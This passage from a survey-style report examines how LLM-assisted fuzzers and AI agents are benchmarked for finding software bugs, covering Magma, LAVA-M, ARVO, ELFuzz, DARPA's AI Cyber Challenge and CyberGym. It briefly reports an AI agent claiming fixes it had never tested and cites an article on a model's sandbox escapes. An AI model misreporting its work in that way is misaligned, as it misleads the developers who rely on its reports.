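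Conventional fuzzers also have an advantage, because their developers have tuned them for years on the kinds of programs that Magma uses. Many of Magma's drivers come from OSS-Fuzz, which runs such fuzzers continuously, and most of the original bug reports mention those drivers. Fuzzers therefore probably found many of the bugs in the first place, which would make the benchmark favor them.

This only partly offsets the problem. Tuning can make AFL++ better at a type of program or check, but a language model can store the trigger for a particular libxml2 bug, which AFL++ doesn't do.

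The published scores also limit how much contamination could have mattered. AIJon's models were given the location and condition of every bug, which is more than most models would remember. AIJon still triggered four fewer bugs than AFL++, so contamination can't explain its result. LLAMAFUZZ led by only one bug, so if memory helped, it didn't help much. Possible contamination matters most for the strong results, such as SeedSmith's immediate triggers and PBFuzz's 57 bugs. But PBFuzz needed 156 attempts to trigger one libxml2 bug, which doesn't look like recall of a known file.

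### One bug from after the cutoff

The cleanest test for memory from pretraining uses bugs that became public after the model's training data ends. RANDLUZZ's developers tried this with one vulnerability. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, and the vulnerability's details and fix appeared in May 2024. *Fuzzing* reports that RANDLUZZ triggered it in 941 seconds. The preparation steps took 752 seconds, which is above the older bugs' average of 616 but well within their range.

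RANDLUZZ can trigger at least one bug that GPT-4o hadn't read about. But the bug report it starts from supplied most of what the model might otherwise have remembered, so the result is weak evidence about tools that search without a report. The program was also a familiar one, xmllint, which is part of libxml2 and one of Magma's drivers. All 14 bugs in RANDLUZZ's main evaluation date from 2020 or earlier, and we can't tell from one newer bug how much memory contributed to those results.

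Larger samples are hard to get. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) searched ARVO for vulnerabilities that developers fixed after GPT-4o mini's release. Only five of them were reproducible Java bugs. Even a tool that succeeded on all five could have a true success rate as low as 55% (the one-sided 95% lower bound).

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) had far more data because it tested detection, which doesn't require running anything. It collected 1,328 samples from 2024 and 2025 for identifying vulnerable lines. GPT-4's best correlation with the correct answers was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the model could do more than recite old answers, though memory may still have raised its score on older bugs.

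### What a cleaner Magma would need

*JavaVulBench* (2026) does this kind of check routinely. For each model, it divides the test bugs into a "risky" group published before the model's cutoff and a "clean" group published afterwards, so it can report a score for the clean group alone. For Magma, the clean group would be empty, because all its bugs seem to date from 2021 or earlier, before the release of any model named in the LLM-assisted evaluations.

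The 246 newer vulnerabilities that Hazimeh and colleagues found in Magma's targets could supply a clean group. At the students' rate of 1.8 hours per bug, porting all of them would take about 440 hours, or 11 working weeks. But the vulnerabilities appeared over roughly four years, so only about 60 would be new to a model whose training data ended a year before the count. Fuzzers triggered a third of the bugs in version 1.3, and at that rate about 20 of the 60 would be left for the comparison. A tool would have to trigger at least six of those that AFL++ missed, and miss none that AFL++ triggered, to show a statistically significant difference. Each newer model would make the clean group smaller.

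A lower score on new bugs wouldn't prove contamination, because the new bugs may be harder. AFL++ can serve as a control. Suppose it triggers 40% of the old bugs and 25% of the new ones, while an LLM-assisted fuzzer triggers 50% and 27%. Both do worse on the new bugs, but the LLM-assisted fuzzer's lead shrinks from ten percentage points to two, which may point to contamination. The control isn't perfect, since bugs that survived years of ordinary fuzzing may be especially hard for AFL++.

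Maintainers could also alter the old bugs. They could change the size of a buffer so that a remembered file no longer overflows it, but a fuzzer can still find one that does. Renaming functions would remove some of the cues that a model might use to recall a bug report. Neither change would hide the general idea of the bug, and maintainers would need to check that each altered version can still be triggered.

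New, private bugs avoid the problem until somebody publishes them. For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA had such bugs added to real programs, including one in the web server nginx. No model could have been trained on a description of that bug before the contest. *SeedSmith* has since printed the code change and an input that triggers the bug, so it is no longer a safe test for models trained on recent papers. Korda and Evron evaluate their tool on unknown vulnerabilities in real projects. This keeps the model from recalling the answers, but nobody can count the bugs the tool missed because there is no complete list of them.

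Magma's proof-of-concept mode worsens the conflict, because a public collection of triggering files would also give the next generation of models an ideal set of answers. Maintainers could instead keep the files private and publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint that would later prove they had the file when they published the hash. Other researchers would then have to trust the maintainers or ask them to run the tests. Secrecy would gain almost nothing for bugs whose triggering files are already in public reports, so it makes sense mainly for bugs that Magma has yet to add.

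## Does a result on one benchmark hold on another?

A fuzzer that beats its baseline on one benchmark often does so on another, but the size of its lead and the ranking of the fuzzers often change. G2Fuzz and SeedSmith both came out ahead on every benchmark their developers reported. But G2Fuzz with GPT-4 found 29% more apparent bugs than AFL++ on UNIFUZZ's programs and at most one extra bug per driver on Magma. SeedSmith's average speedup for AFL++ was 11.5-fold on Magma and 3.1-fold on ARVO. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, so some failures may be unpublished.

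### 47 of 138 and 40 of 127

LLAMAFUZZ, which uses a language model, triggered 47 of the 138 bugs in Magma 1.2, and AFL++ triggered 46 in the same evaluation. On Magma 1.3, which has different program releases and partly different bugs, AFL++ triggered 40 of 127. Nearly all of the gap between LLAMAFUZZ's 34% on Magma 1.2 and AFL++'s 31% on Magma 1.3 therefore comes from the difference between versions rather than from the language model.

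Papers that use Magma also score different subsets of its bugs, so AFL++'s success rate depends on the paper. It triggered all 28 bugs in Locus's evaluation, 17 of 23 (74%) in SeedSmith's and 46 of 138 (33%) in LLAMAFUZZ's. Papers may also use different drivers, which changes the bugs a fuzzer can trigger.

The meaning of "triggered" also changes between benchmarks. Magma counts a bug when the canary's fault condition holds, whether or not the program crashes. In its ARVO experiment, SeedSmith counted a bug only if the program crashed and the sanitizer gave the crash the same label as the archived crash. The sanitizer builds that label from the functions active at the crash, so matching labels can lead to the same mistakes as stack hashing. An input that meets a fault condition without crashing the program would count on Magma but not in the ARVO experiment.

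### LAVA-M's 2,265 copies of one problem

LAVA-M is the standard example of the risk of relying on one benchmark. All its bugs are invalid memory accesses that occur when part of the input equals a fixed number. Its four programs come from `coreutils`, a collection of basic Unix tools, and one of them, `who`, contains 94% of the bugs.

Hazimeh and colleagues ran the seven fuzzers from their 2020 Magma test on LAVA-M as well. The table shows how many bugs each fuzzer triggered in ten 24-hour trials combined.

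| Fuzzer | base64 | md5sum | uniq | who | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 48 | 40 | 29 | 819 | 936 |
| Honggfuzz | 33 | 29 | 13 | 750 | 825 |
| AFL | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| FairFuzz | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| SymCC-AFL | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| MOPT-AFL | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AFLFast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

MOPT-AFL was one of the two best fuzzers on Magma, where AFL++ hardly differed from AFL on most targets. But on LAVA-M, AFL++ triggered 312 times as many bugs as MOPT-AFL. Only Honggfuzz did well on both benchmarks. Choosing a fuzzer by its LAVA-M score would have ruled out MOPT-AFL, which triggered the most bugs in Magma's week-long trials.

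Hazimeh and colleagues attribute a fuzzer's LAVA-M score to whether it has a technique for matching fixed numbers. This fits the results for AFL++ and Honggfuzz, but it doesn't explain why SymCC-AFL, which can calculate the value that satisfies a comparison, triggered only four bugs.

LAVA-M also tests a narrow skill. One of Magma's libpng bugs requires an exact number too, but that number appears nowhere in the program, so a fuzzer can't copy it from a comparison. Honggfuzz, AFL and SymCC-AFL triggered this bug, but AFL++ didn't.

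The inserted code also distorts the programs. Only 5.3% of the code in LAVA-M's version of `who` belongs to the original program. Hazimeh and colleagues estimate that the fuzzers testing it spent 42.9% of their time running the code that checks for planted bugs.

A high score on such a benchmark can lead researchers to credit the wrong technique. In a 2019 critique quoted by Wolff and colleagues, Zeller, Just and Greshake discussed a fuzzer that used gradient descent, a mathematical search method, to get past a program's checks. They argued that gradient descent contributed little to the fuzzer's LAVA-M results, and that most of the success came from a simpler feature that extracted the fixed numbers. A language model that reads the source code could copy those numbers too, so a high LAVA-M score would be weak evidence that it can trigger more complicated bugs.

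In 2024, Schloegel and colleagues described avoiding artificial bugs as implicit community wisdom. The seven-fuzzer experiment supports that advice for LAVA-M, but it doesn't isolate the effect of artificial bugs, because LAVA-M's programs also differ from Magma's. A cleaner test would be to put artificial bugs into Magma's programs and run the same fuzzers on both sets of bugs.

### How varied are Magma's programs?

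A result is more likely to carry over to another benchmark if the first benchmark's programs differ from one another. Hazimeh and colleagues compared how varied the programs in four benchmarks are by recording the processor instructions they executed on their starting files. They ran 284 combinations of program and driver: 25 from Magma, four from LAVA-M, 241 from the Cyber Grand Challenge and 14 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, an older set of real programs.

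They sorted the instructions into 94 categories, such as logical operations and floating-point arithmetic, and calculated the average number in each category for every combination. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 94 averages to a few combined measures. The first four retained about 60% of the variation.

On these measures, LAVA-M's four programs lie close together, as expected of tools that share a codebase. The programs in Magma and the Cyber Grand Challenge are spread widely, with OpenSSL well away from the main clusters. This is good evidence that Magma's programs do more varied work than LAVA-M's, but weaker evidence that they represent software in general, because 11 of the 25 Magma combinations are OpenSSL drivers and the analysis leaves out 40% of the variation.

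The mix of instructions also provides no information about the bugs. To compare the bugs, Hazimeh and colleagues counted how many categories they cover in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Magma's original 118 bugs cover 11 categories, and LAVA-M's cover one. The Cyber Grand Challenge covers more categories than Magma, but its programs are smaller and simpler than most real software.

### SeedSmith on 115 archived bugs

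ARVO includes many more programs than Magma, and SeedSmith's developers tested it on both. This is the best available comparison across benchmarks for an LLM-assisted tool, because the same group ran both tests with the same models, trial length and number of trials.

They drew 200 ARVO bugs at random and dropped those that failed to compile for AFL++ or AFLRun. That left 115 bugs in 26 projects, up from 23 bugs in eight projects on Magma. The sample is therefore random only among bugs that are fairly easy to set up. As on Magma, they gave SeedSmith the faulty function and compared the default starting files with a combined set that included SeedSmith's files.

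At least one fuzzer triggered 59 of the 115 bugs with one of the two sets. The table's bug totals and first two speedups come from *SeedSmith*, and the other rows are calculated from its published trigger times.

| | AFL++ | AFLRun |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs triggered, default files | 26 | 37 |
| Bugs triggered, combined files | 38 | 44 |
| Bugs gained | 17 | 13 |
| Bugs lost | 5 | 6 |
| Average speedup, all 59 bugs | 3.09 | 3.02 |
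| Average speedup, bugs triggered with both sets | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| The same, without immediate triggers | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The direction matches Magma, where both fuzzers also triggered more bugs with the combined files. AFL++'s split of 17 gains to 5 losses would be unlikely by chance (two-sided sign test, p = 0.02), but AFLRun's 13 to 6 is less convincing (p = 0.17). Both p-values treat the bugs as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since 6 of AFL++'s 17 gains were in one chemistry program, InChI.

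The increase for AFL++ was 46% on ARVO and 12% on Magma. The developers attribute the larger gain to ARVO's starting files, which are sparser and less carefully chosen than Magma's. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits SeedAIchemy's result on Magma, where the collected files did better than a single starting file but not better than Magma's curated corpus.

The average speedup, however, was smaller on ARVO than on Magma, mainly because model-written files immediately triggered five of the 23 Magma bugs (22%) but only six of the 115 ARVO bugs (5%). These few bugs largely determine the average on both benchmarks. On bugs that a fuzzer triggered with either set of files, the speedup was 1.46-fold for AFL++ and 1.71-fold for AFLRun, and neither was statistically significant. Without the two immediate triggers in each group, the speedup almost disappears.

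Those last figures are also sensitive to a single bug. With the default files, AFLRun triggered one bug in simdjson, a library for reading JSON data, in an average of 35 seconds. With the combined files, the average was 2.4 hours, which is what nine almost instant triggers and one failed trial would give. Leaving out this bug as well would raise AFLRun's speedup from 0.99 to 1.21.

The developers report that the roughly threefold speedups over all 59 bugs are significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.043. These values match one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would give about 0.07 and 0.09. The average speedups also leave out the 56 bugs that no fuzzer triggered. Counting each of those as a ratio of 1 would lower the average to about 1.8 for both fuzzers.

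*SeedSmith* mainly emphasizes 16 bugs that neither fuzzer triggered with the default files, and calls them "previously unreachable". But OSS-Fuzz originally found the bugs in ARVO by fuzzing, so they were reachable. The published times also show eight bugs that at least one fuzzer triggered with the default files but neither triggered with the combined files. The number of bugs triggered by at least one fuzzer rose from 43 to 51, but gaining 16 bugs and losing eight could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

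A single success in ten trials gives an average time of at least 21.6 hours. Nine of the 16 gains and seven of the eight losses are in that range, so each may rest on one success. The other seven gains, against one loss, are better evidence that SeedSmith helps. In three of the seven, a model-written file triggered the bug immediately, and in a fourth, AFL++ needed about six minutes.

The ARVO results are less useful for comparing the two fuzzers. AFLRun triggered all four simdjson bugs in the table's data, three of them within a minute on average, while AFL++ triggered none with either set of files. A difference that extreme suggests a problem with how one of the fuzzers was set up on that project.

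### ELFuzz and "up to 216.7%" more bugs

Some recent evaluations still use artificial bugs. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) introduced a tool that uses a small language model, CodeLlama-13B, to write Python programs that generate input files. ELFuzz starts with a program that produces random text. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 200 variants, and the tool keeps the ten that together cover the most code.

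To compare bug finding, Chen and colleagues used FixReverter, a tool that undoes fixes for published vulnerabilities, to insert bugs into libxml2, SQLite and the Python interpreter CPython. This resembles Magma's method, but it is automatic and produces far more bugs: 2,180 in libxml2, 780 in SQLite and 1,092 in CPython. Libxml2 almost certainly has not had 2,180 separately reported vulnerabilities, so many of these bugs presumably come from removing code that only resembles a past fix.

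The inserted code prints a number for each bug an input triggers, and Chen and colleagues counted every number printed. An input that triggers three bugs therefore scores three, whereas Magma would count only the first.

They compared ELFuzz with four other ways of generating files:

- Grammarinator, which follows a grammar written by experts
- ISLa, which used the same grammars
- ISLa with extra rules that a companion tool, ISLearn, inferred from examples
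- GLADE, which infers a grammar from example files and mutates those files

Each method generated files for ten minutes, and AFL++ then fuzzed from them for 24 hours, in ten trials. ELFuzz's files led to the most bugs on all three programs. The "up to 216.7%" is its lead over GLADE on SQLite, the largest gap in the experiment, and means about 3.2 times as many bugs. GLADE was not the strongest competitor on SQLite. Grammarinator's files reached 75% of ELFuzz's final bug count there after an average of 18 hours, which GLADE's never did. On libxml2 and CPython, all four alternatives reached 75% of ELFuzz's final count.

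The published times seem to exclude trials that never reached the level being timed. GLADE took an average of 562 minutes to reach 25% of ELFuzz's count on SQLite, but only 455 minutes to reach 50%. A trial can't reach 50% before it reaches 25%, so the second average must cover fewer trials. Grammarinator's 18 hours may also describe only its better trials.

The 24 hours also exclude the time ELFuzz took to write its generators, which was 40.6 hours for SQLite on a machine with an H100 GPU. None of the four baselines was AFL++ with an ordinary collection of test files. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ELFuzz generates better starting files than these grammar-based tools, but it can't show whether ELFuzz would help a project that already has a good collection.

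G2Fuzz's model also writes input generators, and its lead on Magma was tiny. The two results don't conflict, because G2Fuzz left out programs that read text and ELFuzz was tested only on such programs. ELFuzz already has generators for libxml2 and SQLite, which are Magma targets, so these could be tried on Magma's real bugs with little extra work. If the experiment used the same baselines, it would also come close to the cleaner test of artificial bugs that LAVA-M couldn't provide.

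### Why rankings change

Even with identical rules and starting files, a different choice of programs can change the ranking. Wolff and colleagues cite a FuzzBench experiment with 11 fuzzers and 23 programs. Most fuzzers had an average rank within one place of 5.5, although individual programs often had clear winners. Each fuzzer's good results on some programs largely offset its bad results on others, so a different selection of programs could easily have reordered the fuzzers.

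To find out which properties matter, Wolff and colleagues took the coverage rankings of AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Entropic from their experiment on 11 programs and fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how a fuzzer's rank changes with one property while the others stay fixed. Program size had a much larger effect than any property of the starting files. From their published coefficients, the predicted gap between AFL++ and libFuzzer is

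```
AFL++ rank − libFuzzer rank = −1.1 − 0.22 × X
```

When the starting files have low coverage, small size and short running time, AFL++ leads by 2.2 places out of a possible three on the largest of the 11 programs, and the two fuzzers tie on the smallest. A benchmark of small programs could therefore fail to show an advantage that is obvious on large ones.

The equation describes averages, so it can be wrong about a particular program. When the starting files covered more code, AFL++ did better relative to Entropic on an image library but worse on a library for capturing network traffic. *Fuzzing: On Benchmarking Outcome as a Function of Benchmark Properties*, a 2025 revision, adds controlled experiments that change one property at a time. Wolff and colleagues again found several properties that significantly affect how fuzzers compare.

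In *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, Miao, Kummita and colleagues (2025) generated 153 programs with ten adjustable settings and tested 11 fuzzers on them. Performance varied significantly with the features of the programs and how strongly each feature was present. Generated programs make it easier to identify what causes a difference in performance, but they have the same weakness as LAVA-M, since a fuzzer may respond differently to real code.

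Rankings can also change because developers tune a fuzzer to a benchmark. People ran more than 100 FuzzBench experiments on AFL++ in two years, and Wolff and colleagues report concerns that AFL++ had become too closely fitted to FuzzBench's programs. The Magma results suggest that much of AFL++'s improvement was general. Its 2020 scores were close to AFL's, but in Liu and colleagues' 2026 evaluation it triggered more than twice as many bugs per trial.

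Fuzzer rankings are more stable when the programs stay the same. *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Ounjai, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2023) replaced FuzzBench's long runs with many short ones, using 100 different starting files for each program. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with FuzzBench's and was 18 to 61 times faster to produce. Because it used FuzzBench's programs, the correlation is probably higher than it would be for two benchmarks with no programs in common.

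## What do planted bugs say about AI agents and about unknown bugs?

Planted bugs can show whether an AI agent finds the kinds of bugs someone chose to plant. They don't show how many of its reports are wrong, and the agent gets no credit for a real bug that isn't on the benchmark's list. This scoring can miss much of what an agent finds. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and fix bugs in old versions of open-source programs, each with one recorded bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found and fixed some bug in 65.9% of the tasks, but the recorded one in only 22.2%.

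### What a Magma score leaves out

A fuzzer tries millions of inputs that trigger no bug, and Magma rightly doesn't count them because nobody has to read them. An agent that reads code may instead report that a function is faulty. If the report is wrong, a developer has to spend time finding that out.

Conventional code-analysis tools have long had a problem with false alarms. Korda and Evron cite studies in which the share of false alarms ranged from a few percent to over 40%, and a survey in which only about 20% of developers actively used such tools.

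Suppose two agents examine a program with 20 planted bugs, and a developer needs half an hour to check each report. The figures are invented:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 10 | 10 |
| Duplicate reports | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 3 | 80 |
| Total reports | 15 | 100 |
| Checking time | 7.5 hours | 50 hours |
| Checking time per bug found | 45 minutes | 5 hours |

A benchmark that counts only planted bugs would rank these agents equally, but many developers would stop reading agent B's reports long before they got to the tenth bug.

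False alarms are harder to count than hits because a report that matches no planted bug may be wrong or may describe a real bug that nobody knew about. Someone has to check each of these reports unless the agent supplies an input that crashes the program. Requiring such an input removes most false alarms, but it also excludes correct reports of bugs the agent can't trigger.

Many of Magma's bugs are memory errors. An agent may also find a missing permission check, which gives unauthorized users access without causing a crash. Magma's canaries could in principle record such a bug, but someone would have to plant it first.

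Severity doesn't affect the score. A bug that crashes an image viewer counts as much as one that lets an attacker take over a server. An agent also gets no credit for a real bug in code that Magma's drivers can't reach, or in any program outside the nine targets.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, covered several of these gaps. Seven teams entered systems that had to find bugs, write fixes and judge other tools' reports without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model use. The organizers planted 63 bugs in real C and Java programs. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted bug, so the teams could find only unknown bugs there.

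According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted bugs (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the number of planted bugs as 70, so early reports may put the share found at 77%.

Cen Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs to see how much of this needed a language model. They used 16 processor cores per driver, in three runs of up to six hours. Subtraction gives the last row of the table.

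| Planted bugs | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Ordinary fuzzing, a standard method, found 54% of the bugs in 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $360 at 4 cents an hour. The winner, Team Atlanta, used roughly $103,000 of its allowance. This comparison favors fuzzing, because the experimenters ran it only on drivers that could trigger a planted bug, and it didn't have to fix anything. Still, fuzzing's result makes the headline figure of 86% less impressive.

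The split by language matters more for Magma, whose targets are C and C++ programs. The teams added eight bugs to the 30 that fuzzing found in C, and 14 to the four it found in Java. Magma may therefore test language models where they add least to fuzzing. But part of the difference comes from the design, because the organizers made several of the C challenges easy for fuzzers to test fixing and sorting instead, and the Java programs had poorer starting files.

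The teams also had information that the fuzzers lacked. Of the 22 bugs that only the teams found, 15 were in challenges that showed the teams which code had just changed, so much of their advantage came from knowing where to search.

#### Paying for wrong answers

The challenge's scoring reduced a team's points when too many of its submissions were wrong. The published examples fit this formula, where accuracy is the share of submissions that were correct:

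```
multiplier = 1 − (1 − accuracy)^4
```

At 90% accuracy a team lost almost none of its points, at 50% it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%. Correct duplicates didn't lower the accuracy of a team's triggering inputs. Under the same rule, invented agent A would lose 0.2% of its points and B would lose 41%. The rule is lenient, since few developers would be content with a tool that was wrong half the time.

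The penalty for inaccuracy still changed the result. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220, but Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, behind Trail of Bits. Second place paid $3 million and third place paid $1.5 million.

The organizers also tested directly whether the teams' systems could spot false alarms. They sent the teams 13 reports in the format of a code-analysis tool, five of them false. The team 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish nine. A system that accepted every report would have judged eight correctly, so with only 13 reports, these scores are weak evidence that either team's system can do this.

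Systems had trouble identifying duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 triggering inputs for a single bug before it ran out of resources and crashed. In shadowsocks, a network proxy, five planted overflows in one function differed only by line number, and some systems wrongly merged them. But some systems wrote a single patch that fixed all five, so it's debatable whether they should count as five bugs.

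The final ranking is a poor guide to which team's methods find bugs best. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the competition, and Cen Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliably applying basic techniques would have been enough to finish in the top three.

#### SeedSmith's part

SeedSmith was part of one team's entry in the final. *SeedSmith* reports that the tool's files triggered 20 targets directly and helped fuzzers reach seven unknown bugs, four of which no other team found.

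This is better evidence of practical use than SeedSmith's Magma result, where the experimenters took each function from a known crash. But the developers don't say how many functions SeedSmith tried in the final, so nobody can compare the 20 with its five immediate triggers out of 23 on Magma. They also don't report what the same entry would have found without SeedSmith.

### CyberGym and past OSS-Fuzz bugs

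*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. In the main test, an agent gets the program's source code from just before the fix and a short description of the bug. The agent has to produce an input that crashes that version but not the fixed one.

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the bugs, the best result among models without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 succeeded on 22.0% of a random subset of 300 bugs. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.4% with the description and 3.5% without it. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between bugs published before and after a model's training data ended.

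These scores mainly measure whether a bug can be reproduced, as do the directed tools' scores on Magma. The 3.5% figure comes closer to measuring discovery, but it counts only the recorded bug.

CyberGym covers far more projects than Magma but not many more kinds of fault. Success requires a sanitizer crash, so the test is limited to memory errors and similar faults. Because fuzzers originally found all of its bugs, a high score would show that an agent can do what fuzzers have already done, perhaps faster. It wouldn't show whether the agent can find bugs that fuzzers miss.

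### When the agent finds a different bug

Shi and colleagues extended this work to 920 bugs in 139 projects. Their agents get no description and have to find a bug, trigger it and fix it, normally within 90 minutes and $10 of model use. The first column of results counts any bug whose fix passed the automatic tests. The second counts only runs in which the fix also stopped the recorded bug.

| Model | Any bug | Recorded bug |
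|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |

The gap between agents depends on whether any bug counts or only the recorded one. GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 percentage points on any bug but by less than two on the recorded bug. Opus 4.6 without a cost limit trailed GPT-5.4 on the first measure and beat it on the second. Magma's scoring resembles the second measure, so it could also hide a large difference between two agents.

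The 65.9% in the first column doesn't necessarily mean about 600 different bugs. The 920 tasks come from only 139 projects, so an agent may score repeatedly by finding the same easy bug in several versions of one program. Many of the extra bugs may also be old ones that developers have since fixed.

Some of the fixes are probably wrong too. When Cen Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching agents on the AI Cyber Challenge's bugs, manual review rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Those agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, so the rate for GPT-5.4 may be lower.

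The agents' own accounts can't replace such checks. Shi and colleagues reviewed 200 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found failed runs in which the agent claimed a successful fix it had not tested.

The spending limit also affects scores. Removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6%, a larger difference than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when both had that limit.

### What a count of new bugs is worth

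The obvious response to the weaknesses of planted bugs is to count the previously unknown bugs an agent finds in current software. Finding one is useful, and the agent can't have copied the answer from a published report.

Wang and colleagues ran two models on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and GPT-5 produced 56. After checking these by hand and removing duplicates, they confirmed seven unknown bugs from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Four bugs were found by both models, so the total was 25. OSS-Fuzz supports all the projects, which makes this total more impressive than the same number of new bugs in untested software.

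But because the total is unknown, the 22 bugs could be most of those within reach or a tiny fraction of them, and the count doesn't show which kinds GPT-5 missed.

GPT-5 was also not compared with a fuzzer on the same budget. OSS-Fuzz had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025, or about four a day since its launch, so GPT-5's 22 equal roughly five days of its average output. But OSS-Fuzz runs continuously and had years to find the easy bugs first. A fairer comparison would run AFL++ on the same 431 projects, starting on the same day, with a budget equal to the cost of the model runs.

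Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym is a reliable guide to real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in the search for new bugs. That's encouraging, but with only two models the rankings would agree half the time by chance.

The AI Cyber Challenge is stronger evidence because it had both planted and unknown bugs. Every team found at least one unknown bug. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, including one that the program's maintainers found and fixed at about the same time. Cen Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. These counts can't give a detection rate, because the total number of unknown bugs isn't known. The planted bugs can, but only for bugs like them. The ordinary fuzzing runs provide a baseline for the planted bugs, but the published results don't show how many of the 25 unknown bugs fuzzing would have found.

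New-bug counts also depend on who confirms the bugs. Wang and colleagues confirmed 34 in all, including nine found by accident during the benchmark runs. Developers had fixed ten of the 34 by the time the paper was published. The others may also be real, but a count of fixed bugs is harder to dispute than a count of reported ones.

### Old models on Magma, new tests elsewhere

The models tested on Magma, such as Llama 2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are much less capable than today's. The newest model in the evaluations described here is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

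CyberGym-E2E gives some idea of the gap between older and newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and fixed a bug in 10.6% of an earlier set of 615 tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so in 65.9% of the full 920. GPT-5.4 is no longer new either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's latest models on November 9, and Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at discovering vulnerabilities than its predecessor.

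A newer model wouldn't help every tool equally. SeedSmith's developers expect its files to improve as models get better at understanding code. This is plausible because SeedSmith's success depends on working out what makes a function crash. AIJon has less to gain, since annotations written by human experts didn't beat AFL++ either.

AI companies now mostly report tests other than Magma and CyberGym. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, lists five evaluations of cyber capability: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. Its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again highlights all of these except CyScenarioBench.

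CyberGym has been more prominent than Magma in such documents. Its developers list Claude, Kimi and GLM system cards that use it, and Endor Labs, a security company, notes that it appeared in the launch chart for Claude Fable 5. Endor Labs adds that the tests in that chart mostly measure reproduction and offensive ability, and that Fable 5 did much worse on the company's own test of fixing vulnerabilities, where 19.0% of the model's solutions passed the security checks.

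One reason to change tests is that models reach the top score. *Section 3*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model was given 35 Cybench security puzzles and solved them all on the first attempt. In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which helped hide how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

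Magma's scores are still well below 100%, but some of its bugs may be impossible to trigger. A much stronger model could therefore trigger every bug that can be triggered and still get a score that looks mediocre.
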